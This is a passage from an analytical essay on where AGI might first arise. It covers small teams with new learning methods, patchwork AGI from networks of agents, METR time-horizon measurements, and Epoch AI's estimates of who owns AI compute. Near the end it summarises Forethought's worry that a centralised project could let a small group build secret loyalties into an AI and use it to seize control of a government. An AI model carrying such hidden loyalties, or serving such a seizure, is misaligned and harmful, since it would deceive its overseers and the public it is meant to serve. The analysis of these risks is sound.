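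The 30-year figure also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any individual started learning. If researchers had to repeat much of evolution's search, they would need far more compute. Byrnes replies that the inherited part of the brain's design is simple enough for a small team to work out by trial and error. But those experiments would add to the cost. If the final run used a tenth of the research compute, as OpenAI's did in 2024, a $1.4 million run would imply a total of $14 million.

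The leading labs passed 10²⁴ FLOP years ago. GPT-4's training used about 20 times that amount and Grok 4's about 500 times, yet neither ended the debate over whether AGI had arrived. Either present methods learn much less efficiently than the brain, as Byrnes believes, or one lifetime of brain computation is the wrong comparison because evolution had already done much of the learning. The brain estimate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

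### Why nobody has found the method

One objection is that somebody should have found such a valuable method by now. Companies have spent billions of dollars on AI, and people rarely overlook a very profitable technology for years after it becomes possible to invent. Byrnes accepts that such cases are rare but gives examples, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to causal inference, the study of how to work out what causes what, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it.

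Another of Byrnes's examples has since changed. In 2025 he cited the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had proved it, despite a $1 million prize and the promise of lasting fame. He added that even billions of dollars might not have been enough, and that the eventual proof could be elegant.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's AI model, Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks. Alpöge chose which approaches to pursue, and Claude proposed and developed the arguments. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Two groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’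 greatest challenge*.

The Riemann hypothesis can therefore no longer serve as an example of a problem that effort might never solve. Byrnes's underlying point still holds, because a proof existed during the 167 years in which nobody found it, and a learning method could likewise exist undiscovered. It is still unclear whether the proof is fundamentally simple. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands it. Mathematicians may eventually find a much shorter version.

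One mathematician directed the work on the proof, but he had an internal version of Claude that outsiders could not use. If progress on hard problems increasingly depends on models like this, the large labs have an advantage even in the search for ideas. However, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still checking a rival 900-page draft proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, someone also solved the problem without a lab's model.

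Finding a new learning method differs from proving a theorem. Alpöge and Claude knew exactly which statement they had to prove, and they could use Lean to check whether each step was valid. Researchers looking for a new learning method can test their ideas on small problems, but the results may not show whether a method would lead to general intelligence.

### Whether the large labs would get there first

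Language models might reach AGI before any new method is ready. Byrnes replies that they never will, even with further training and better tools, but he does not argue for this in the essay and expects events to settle it soon. The Riemann proof counts against part of his view, that imitation naturally limits language models to existing human knowledge, because Claude went beyond that knowledge in mathematics. Mathematics may be a special case, since a computer can check the answers and a developer can reward a model for correct ones. Running a business offers no such quick and reliable check, so the proof does not show that a language model could do everything Byrnes requires of AGI.

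The AI systems in large labs could also discover the new method themselves. Byrnes expects language models to help human researchers as search engines and programming tools do, without becoming researchers. This reply was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. Alpöge has said that Claude often outpaced him, and some of its technical advances went beyond his command of the mathematics. Byrnes also says that he hardly minds who finds the method, because his main concern is the danger that follows. That is a reasonable point about safety, but it does not help the case for a small team, since a method found by a lab's AI would probably give that lab the first AGI.

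Even if an outsider found the method, a lab might be the first to make it work. Greenblatt expects early versions of any new method to be inefficient, so they would first become useful on a very large cluster. He predicts that someone with far more hardware would use the same approach to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He also expects developers to combine the new method with language models, which the labs already have. Byrnes doubts that the combination would help.

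He had already answered the point about clusters in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. Researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones. A university group or start-up with a promising method might first try to reach human level on the machines it already had, because rewriting the program for thousands of chips and persuading someone to pay for them would take time.

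The small team's chances therefore depend largely on how much work remains once others can see that the method is promising. Thirty person-years of work would take a team of three ten years, while a lab could assign 100 people and, if they could divide the work efficiently, finish in under four months. If only one person-year remained, the team of three could finish in four months, perhaps before anyone else took them seriously. The team's chances are best if almost no work remains or if it keeps its method secret. Secrecy would depart from the open publishing that Byrnes describes, and if the team did publish, the labs would be among the tens of thousands of actors able to use the result.

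Scott Alexander reaches a conclusion more favourable to the labs in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He expects AGI to use neural networks because the human brain is one, and probably to use deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. The missing "new paradigm" might then be about as large an advance as the transformer, which was nine years old at the time, or modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

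Alexander estimates when such an advance might come using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last comparable advance was *a* years ago, one version of the rule gives the chance that the next will arrive within *t* years as t/(a + t). This chance is 50% when *t* equals *a*, and 25% when *t* is a third of *a*. This matches his estimates of a 25% chance of another advance as large as the transformer within three years, and of one as large as deep learning within about five. These numbers are very rough because the rule uses only one past interval for each kind of advance.

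Alexander thinks that once a new method is discovered, any large lab willing to bet on it could quickly train a very large model with it. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he says that most of this time went on scaling up, and the labs now have the computing power. He also thinks that labs will not risk switching while language models keep improving. That leaves outsiders some time to develop an alternative, although he expects the labs to try existing proposals if progress stalls.

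His argument is strongest if the new method still works better with more compute. If Byrnes is right that a few chips are enough, a lab's data centres would matter less in determining who builds AGI first, though they would still let the lab try many more variations at once.

### Well-funded companies with other methods

Some companies fall between the basement team and the frontier lab. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in 2024. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion without releasing a product. Later that year, Sutskever said AI needed new research ideas as well as greater scale. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence. The company works on world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. LeCun thinks the first AGI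 may come from deep learning but not from language models.

At $2 per chip-hour, $3 billion would buy about 2×10²⁷ FLOP. That is enough for about 2,000 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, the middle estimate of the computation a human brain does while growing up, but only four runs the size of Grok 4's training run. A company with this much money could test a brain-like method many times without a larger company's help. If the method needed frontier-scale runs, the company would soon have to raise more money or find a partner with a data centre.

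Both founders had led research at large AI companies, and investors knew their work. If either company built the first AGI, it would show that a new organisation with a different method could beat the established labs, but it would be much weaker evidence that an unknown group with a few gaming chips could.

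## The argument that AGI could emerge from many interacting agents

The idea that intelligence might arise in a network without anyone designing it is older than today's AI agents. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge listed several ways superhuman intelligence might appear. One was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up".

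Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Free University of Brussels, has developed a related idea, the global brain. He compares the people and computers on the internet to the neurons of a single brain. In the 1990s he and Johan Bollen proposed that the web could learn by strengthening the links that people followed often and adding direct links between pages that people reached one after another.

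Connection alone is no reason to expect general intelligence. An artificial neural network also consists of simple connected units, but its output is useless until training adjusts the connections. Natural selection and learning shaped the brain's connections in a comparable way. Nothing selects or trains the internet as a whole for intelligence. Engineers improve it to deliver data quickly and reliably, which requires no ability to reason or plan. Heylighen's adaptive links would give the web a kind of learning, but mainly about which pages people want to visit together.

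In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that better networks and organisations could make humanity collectively more capable, but that AI research was a likelier route to anything far beyond human ability. He also objected to the idea that the internet might become intelligent by accident, since people find machine intelligence very hard to build even on purpose. He found another version more plausible, in which many people spend years improving search, data formats, software agents and the rules by which those agents interact, until somebody adds the last missing ingredient.

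### From AI services to patchwork AGI

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, described in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) how such a system might grow out of ordinary AI development. Developers mostly build AI to perform particular tasks, such as translating text. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI could take them over one by one. The result would be a service for almost every task, including developing new services. Each service would have a limited job, but together they could match a general agent, even on unfamiliar work. Drexler expected people to keep choosing which services to develop, so in his account general ability is spread across many systems but does not arise by accident.

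In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the idea to present-day agents, focusing on unplanned emergence. They suggest that agents might combine either by acting as a unit, as a company does, or by pursuing their own ends in a market where prices carry information between them. Either way, the group could do things that none of its members could do alone.

In the patchwork account, customers would select the network for ability. A combination of agents that produces good legal advice would get more work than one that produces bad advice, giving its owners a reason to keep it together. This is a much coarser signal than training. A training run adjusts billions of weights in response to errors, whereas a dissatisfied customer can do little more than complain or go elsewhere. Customers also pay for particular jobs, so general ability would be a by-product of demand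 for many different kinds of work.

### How a network might become general

The process starts with specialisation. Developers add scaffolding to a model, meaning instructions and software that control how it works through a task and which tools it can use. Scaffolding for tax returns might make the agent check each figure against the relevant rule. This makes the agent better at tax returns but may make it worse at other work, so two agents built on the same model can have different strengths.

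Cost encourages further specialisation. Suppose a frontier model costs $1 per invoice and makes a mistake on 1% of them, while a small specialised model costs 2 cents and makes a mistake on 2%. If each mistake costs $10 to correct, the average total cost per invoice is $1.10 with the frontier model and 22 cents with the small one. A business with thousands of invoices would choose the small model. Tomašev and colleagues argue that specialists would often remain slightly cheaper even if frontier model prices fell sharply.

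Specialized agents are of little use to each other unless they can communicate. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives models a standard way to connect to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol gives agents a standard way to communicate with each other. Such standards let an agent find and use another agent's skills without a programmer building a special connection. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these protocols may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

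An orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others, can then send each task to the agent with the best skills or tools for it. If no agent can do the task, the orchestrator can divide it, restate it or ask several agents to collaborate. The four agents in the earlier financial report example worked this way. On an open market, four different firms might own them, and the orchestrator might replace the agent that reads company filings with a cheaper one the next day.

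The example shows how the mechanism works, but it is weak evidence that a network is necessary, because the agents differ mainly in their tools. One capable agent with a search engine, a document reader and a program for running code could attempt the whole report itself. A more convincing example would need abilities that developers cannot easily put into one agent.

Digital agents have some advantages over human organisations. They can exchange information very quickly, and one coordinator can deal directly with every member of a group, which removes the need for layers of management. How soon a dense network of agents forms depends on how difficult it is for businesses to adopt them. When factories adopted electricity, they had to reorganise before they saw much benefit. A similar need to reorganise could keep the network sparse for years, but it could grow very rapidly if agents are cheap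 and easy to connect.

The final step could therefore be slow or fast. The network might gradually gain skills until it could do nearly everything, with no obvious point at which it became general. Or the skills might already exist when somebody released a much better orchestrator, and the change would be sudden, much as with Bostrom's missing ingredient. Tomašev and colleagues also allow for a network with no central orchestrator, in which agents find one another and buy the skills they lack.

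### How anyone would recognise it

A laboratory can give a single model a set of tests, but a network has changing members and no single owner. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its agents can solve alone, across enough areas to count as general intelligence. They suggest tracking three things:

- the difficulty of the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete;
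- how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability;
- whether some agents settle into stable, closely connected groups, which the paper calls "intelligence cores".

They add that if the change is gradual, watching the rate of improvement may be more useful than waiting for the network to cross a threshold.

These signs are sensible but incomplete. The paper does not specify how many areas are enough, and the first test requires knowing what each agent can do alone. Watching for closely connected groups requires records of which agents worked together. The paper recommends a controlled marketplace in which every agent has a verified identity and tamper-proof logs record its actions. An unplanned patchwork on the open internet would be much harder to detect, because the records would belong to many firms with no duty to share them.

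### Whether the origin would really lie outside the labs

Frontier labs train many of the models on which such agents run, so a patchwork AGI would owe much of its ability to them. Tomašev and colleagues do not dispute this. They are concerned with safety, and a lab that has tested each model thoroughly may never have tested the models in combination. Their case that AGI could originate among interacting agents is convincing if "originate" refers to intention, but less so if it refers to where the ability came from.

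The paper lists it as an advantage that the agents may be copies of a single base model, which makes them less likely to work at cross purposes. But similar agents can add less to one another. If every agent in a patchwork were a copy of one model with different instructions and tools, that model would already have the mental abilities for every role. Its developer would have a strong claim to have produced the AGI, since the network would mostly have supplied organisation. The case for a separate origin is stronger when the agents come from several developers and have learned different things.

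The orchestrator raises another difficulty, since somebody usually designs it. Tomašev and colleagues set aside projects that deliberately assemble AGI from modules, because those developers could build in safeguards. They also suggest that an automated process might introduce the orchestrator. A company could fall between these cases if it released a better orchestrator to win customers and the agents it connected became generally intelligent. The company would not have intended this, but it would have made the decisive change and would probably be the first candidate for originator. The sudden version of the hypothesis is therefore less spontaneous than it appears. The gradual version has no such originator, but it depends entirely on market pressure to turn a collection of useful services into a general intelligence.

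People might also supply the ability that the agents lack. Any set of tools becomes "general" if a capable person uses it, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that human participation arguably makes the idea trivial. They answer that the collective would still count as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if agents set the objectives, coordinated the work and hired people only for narrow expert jobs or physical tasks.

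This is a reasonable test, but it conflicts with another passage in the same paper, which describes a mature agent economy as one in which "the primary human role is orchestration and verification". To pass the test, the agents must do the orchestration themselves. An economy in which people decide what to do, divide the work and check the results might be enormously productive, but it would be hard to call it an artificial general intelligence.

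### The premise that single models are limited

A patchwork would produce the first AGI only if no single model got there sooner. Tomašev and colleagues argue that individual models reason at an expert level on some hard problems but make embarrassing mistakes on easier ones. They add that most models cannot manage software tasks longer than three hours, citing *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In that paper, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, introduced a measure called the time horizon.

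METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how time horizons are measured. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human completion time. The time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%, so an agent with a three-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person three hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people, so the horizon does not measure how long the agent works.

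METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. It added Claude Opus 4.5 in the month the patchwork paper appeared, with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). The best model had therefore already passed three hours, although the paper's statement about "most" models could still have been true. By April 2026, Lee (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

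METR then added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon grows from 3 hours to 27 in a little over 11 months, roughly the time between the patchwork paper and METR's update. A three-hour limit is therefore no longer a good reason to expect single models to need help from a network.

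The exact figures are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put the November figure between 12 and 62 hours, and even 12 hours is four times the limit in the paper.

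The three-hour premise did not clearly support the patchwork argument in any case, because a short horizon could hold back a network of agents as well as a single model. METR counts a task as long only if it is a coherent piece of work that can't easily be split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. A network of agents with short horizons is good at dividing up separate problems but would struggle with this kind of work.

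Agents perform much less impressively on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the company's researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On this measure, the three-hour limit still describes frontier agents fairly well. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests.

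METR's clean, self-contained tasks probably make agents look more capable than they are at messy jobs that depend on background knowledge. Agents' abilities also remain uneven, as Tomašev and colleagues described. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

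Uneven abilities support the patchwork hypothesis only if different agents have different gaps. Combining an agent that reads legal documents well with one that writes good code makes a more capable system. But if every available model has poor judgement about which research is worth doing, a network of those models can get that judgement only from people. METR's results on hard-to-check work suggest that at least some of the remaining gaps are shared across models. A lab that found a way to train judgement would close the gap in its own model first, and a network would gain the ability only when agents based on that model joined it.

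Genewein and colleagues discuss large collectives of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which places the collectives' main effect after AGI exists. This view is compatible with the patchwork paper's, and Matija Franklin is an author of both papers. Collectives could be very powerful once individual agents are generally intelligent, even if general intelligence first arises another way.

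### Two theories of divided intelligence

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a mathematical argument that systems of specialised agents should beat single models. They assume that real-world work consists of K separate kinds of task, each with its own best setting of a model's weights. A single model has to use one setting for everything. Its loss is then approximately

Σ αₖLₖ(θₖ*) + ½ Σ αₖ‖θ − θₖ*‖²

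where αₖ is the share of work that belongs to task k, Lₖ is the loss on that task, θₖ* is the best setting for it and θ is the single model's compromise. The first sum is the loss that a team of perfect specialists would have. The second is the penalty for compromise, which grows as θ gets further from each specialist's setting. The distance is weighted so that it counts for more on tasks where a small change in the weights does a lot of damage.

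The larger claimed advantage concerns data. Let D be the number of independent quantities needed to describe any input, and d the number needed for the most complicated single task. With N training examples, the single model's error is proportional to N^(−1/D), while the specialists' combined error is proportional to K × N^(−1/d). If D is 20 and d is 5, halving the error takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as many examples for the single model, but only 2⁵ (32) times as many for the specialists. With ten specialists (K = 10) and all other constants equal to one, the specialists do better only above about 4.6 million examples.

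The conclusion depends on giving the specialists a large advantage. Each specialist receives its task in the simplest possible form, while the single model has to learn without knowing that the tasks have any simpler structure. The main calculation also assumes that a router nearly always picks the right specialist. Real tasks draw on shared abilities such as language, arithmetic and common sense, which a single model can learn once but ten specialists would each have to learn separately.

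Liao and colleagues analyse routing mistakes, which become more common as the number of specialists grows. They conclude that there is an ideal number, with too little specialisation below it and too many routing errors above it. Their printed formula does not quite support this, because its first term is proportional to K, the number of specialists. If d stays fixed, the errors from specialists and from routing both increase as K rises. An ideal number above one exists only if dividing the work more finely also makes each task simpler, which lowers d.

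Liao and colleagues then extend the theory to agents that pass work along a chain or through a branching network. The chance that the whole job succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success. If the four agents in the financial example each succeeded 90% of the time when the others' work was sound, the report would be right only about 66% of the time. They therefore recommend adding critics after long chains and votes before critical decisions to stop errors from spreading. They acknowledge that current multi-agent systems often fail, and attribute this to poor design and misaligned agents.

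This remedy supports deliberate construction much more than spontaneous emergence. A company can decide where to put the critics, whereas an open market would add them only where customers noticed the errors and paid for checks. Liao and colleagues also hope that researchers with limited resources could match a large model by combining moderately sized specialists. If they are right, this would help the small teams discussed in the previous section, but those teams would be building AGI deliberately. Large labs can use the same principle inside one model. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, contains many sub-networks and a router that sends each input to a few of them, and the developer trains them all together.

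In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) asks whether a collection of narrow experts should be called intelligent. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell had argued that it should not, because intelligence means doing "more with less", as physicists do when they apply the inverse square law to gravity, light and sound. In their view, a system that only adds one skill to another is no more intelligent than a collection of calculators.

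Kilov replies that most human expertise is also an accumulation of narrow skills. In one experiment, people read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting up his army and sending the groups in from different directions. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is similar, to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but only 3 of 15 people found it without a hint. Specialists also often do badly just outside their field. Neurologists are poor at diagnosing heart conditions, and experienced accountants adapted worse than novices to a new tax rule. Kilov concludes that if people count as intelligent, an "archipelago" of millions of specialised modules should count as well.

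This answers the objection that a patchwork is the wrong kind of thing to be an AGI. It is weaker evidence that a patchwork would have the necessary abilities. A neurologist who cannot reliably diagnose heart disease could retrain as a cardiologist, and people as a group keep inventing new specialities. A fixed set of modules could do neither. Drexler's system avoids this problem by including a service that develops new services, but that service would need much of the general learning ability that the argument is supposed to explain.

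Kilov also does not require the experts to be separate agents. He thinks current language models already work somewhat like an archipelago, with a vast number of specialised patterns inside one system. Both 2026 papers therefore allow for a collection of specialists that one developer trains as a single model, in which case AGI could still originate in a frontier lab.

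## Who owns and uses the world's AI computing power

In the case for the frontier labs, compute is the easiest part to check, because chips cost money, draw power and fill buildings that satellites can photograph. Which company has the most compute depends on whether one counts the chips it owns or the chips it uses. OpenAI owns very few chips but probably used more than any other AI developer at the end of 2025. Google owns more than anyone else but rents many of them to other companies, including its competitor Anthropic.

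### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, known as hyperscalers, have the five largest fleets of data centres. They rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers estimate each chipmaker's total sales, mainly from revenue and average prices, and then divide those sales among buyers.

Chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres are easy to assign to an owner, but Nvidia's chips, which provide most of the world's AI compute, are harder because Nvidia has many customers. Nvidia has said that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers, and financial analysts have estimated how much each one buys. The researchers compared these estimates with the companies' capital spending. Analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024.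 If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom. That seemed unlikely, so the researchers raised their estimate of Meta's 2025 share to about 13%.

Large buyers also get a discount. If hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than other buyers, each of their dollars buys (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips as the average price would suggest. With h at 50% and d between 5% and 10%, each dollar buys 3% to 6% more chips than at the average price.

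Electricity capacity is the best evidence of how much computing power a company uses. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used that figure, the power drawn by each type of Nvidia server and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling to estimate that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million. The two methods rely on different evidence, so their agreement makes the estimate more credible.

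The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Its power figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for investors, and OpenAI had a reason to make a competitor look small. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a lower figure still. The bill may have been low because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

For Google DeepMind, the researchers had to work down from Google's whole fleet:

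- Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which about 69% were running, or 3.42 million.
- About half of Google's AI compute went to its cloud business. The researchers guessed that Google DeepMind's models used 35% of that half, because businesses use Gemini through Google's cloud.
- They guessed that Google DeepMind used 57% of the other half, and that the rest went to products such as advertising.
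- Google DeepMind's overall share was therefore about 46%, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

Its true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. To reflect this uncertainty, the researchers run each calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, then report the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. That range covers only the uncertainties the researchers thought to include. Converting chips to H100-equivalents is also approximate, since it leaves out differences in memory and software. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training.

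### Who owns the chips

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's latest figures. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Google's own TPU chips account for almost 4 million of these. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total.

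Most of the remaining quarter or so probably belongs to neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. CoreWeave, the largest, had about 850,000 H100-equivalents. Among the frontier labs, only xAI, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, owned most of the compute it used.

Epoch AI earlier gave a lower figure for the hyperscalers' share, about two-thirds, up from about 60%. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April 2026 correction that probably explains most of the difference. The researchers had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other", which added about 1 million H100-equivalents to the world total. If the hyperscalers had 14.2 million H100-equivalents, they would own 71% of a total of 20 million but 68% of a total of 21 million.

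China's share also depends on what one counts. The 5% figure leaves out chips smuggled in despite US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the roughly 1.2 million that Chinese companies had acquired legally would bring China's total to about 1.9 million, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave China about 15%, but it covered only a sample of over 500 supercomputers and counted them by location, not owner. None of these figures includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

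### Who uses them

Epoch AI estimated how much compute the five largest US developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
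| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Buyers had received about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were operating, and the five developers used about 38% of them.

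That percentage could be far off. The low ends of the ranges add up to 27% and the high ends to 55%, although the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million chips were operating, and 6.1 million would be 51% of them. But fewer of Google's and Meta's chips would also have been running, which would bring the share back below half. Epoch AI concluded that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

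Much of the rest serves purposes that have little to do with AGI. Meta uses large neural networks to choose which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram, and Google has similar systems. Other companies use AI chips for video generation, biology or robotics, or to run open-weight models.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from other companies. Among these suppliers, Google has the clearest conflict of interest, since it supplies Anthropic and runs a competing lab. But a supplier can't easily withdraw suddenly, because cloud contracts often last about five years, and both labs have spread their business across more companies. Amazon has built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic with about 700,000 of Amazon's own chips. Anthropic has also ordered $21 billion of TPUs, Google's AI chips, directly from Broadcom, which makes them with Google. Anthropic could own 10% to 20%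 of the TPUs produced in 2026.

### How far concentration could go

The largest labs have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. In a simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. OpenAI and Anthropic are close to this starting point, since their medians add up to 18% of the 16 million chips in operation. The two labs' share after t years is

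20% × (4/3)^t

The formula gives 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. It passes 100% before the end of the sixth year, so either the labs would have to grow more slowly or the world would have to build chips faster.

Building chips faster would be extremely expensive. Capital spending on AI was heading for about $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and it already consumed most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. Once the labs used nearly all the available compute, quadrupling their compute every year would require spending to more than double annually, even with cheaper chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or about 8% of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

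AI would still progress if computing power grew more slowly. Companies could keep adding chips at a constant level of spending, the chips would improve, and researchers could look for better methods. But the labs would gain less each year from extra hardware, so a newcomer with a better method might find it easier to catch up.

### What is left for newcomers

The concentration of compute limits who can train the largest models. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run in two years could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if current trends held. According to the median estimates, none of the five developers had that much at the end of 2025, and neither did China as a whole.

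Epoch AI found that the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, and a newcomer took two years to build a site equal to today's largest, the record would be about 11 times higher by the time the site opened.

Renting chips is faster. The five developers left about 10 million H100-equivalents to everyone else at the end of 2025, and the 10²⁷ FLOP run in the earlier example would need only about 3% of that for 100 days. Most of those chips are already used for other work, but their owners can reassign them. SpaceX, for example, has begun renting chips to other companies.

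Reflection AI, a start-up, pays SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. If Reflection AI pays the same rate, it gets about 46,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's in about ten months. A well-funded start-up can therefore rent enough computing power for a very large run, but the run would take longer than at a frontier lab. At $4.50 an hour, the 10²⁷ FLOP run would cost $3.1 billion, compared with $1.4 billion at the earlier price of $2.

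Rented chips may become harder to find. Rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. But ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería a los* (2026) reports an estimate by the Chinese technology company Tencent that computing centres in China use less than 30% of their AI chips' capacity on average. This spare capacity would help a newcomer only if enough of the chips were in one place and fast enough for training.

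More compute does not necessarily mean better models. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that Google DeepMind was behind both Anthropic and OpenAI in agentic coding, though it had probably used more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five but had done the largest known training run. Labs also divide their compute differently. In 2025 Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training, compared with about half at OpenAI, so the gap between their research efforts was smaller than the gap in the table.

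### A single national project

Governments could combine the labs' compute in a single project, an idea the research group Forethought considers in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Supporters hope this would end the race between Western labs, a race that may tempt them to neglect safety. With the labs' combined chips, the project might also develop AGI faster and gain a larger lead over China, leaving time to slow down when the risks were greatest. It could have the government's best protection against spies, who would have fewer security systems to break into.

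Each of these benefits is uncertain. China might respond by combining its own labs or trying harder to steal the project's models. A large project could be bureaucratic and less inventive. Its leaders might also find it politically difficult to pause after promising to beat China. Competition can also improve safety, because labs examine each other's systems and want to appear responsible.

Forethought mainly objects that a single project would concentrate too much power. No other Western developer would have both the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public. A small group could find it easier to build secret loyalties into the AI and use it to seize control of the government. The project could have checks and balances, but its leaders might later ignore them. Forethought's best guess is that centralisation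 would do more harm than good, though it stresses that this is very uncertain.

The five developers together used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI did alone. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would equal only about 11 months of that growth. On the scaling figures used earlier, it would remove only about 17% of the avoidable loss. The project would also have to stop serving the labs' customers to use all those chips for research, and make software written for different kinds of chip work together.

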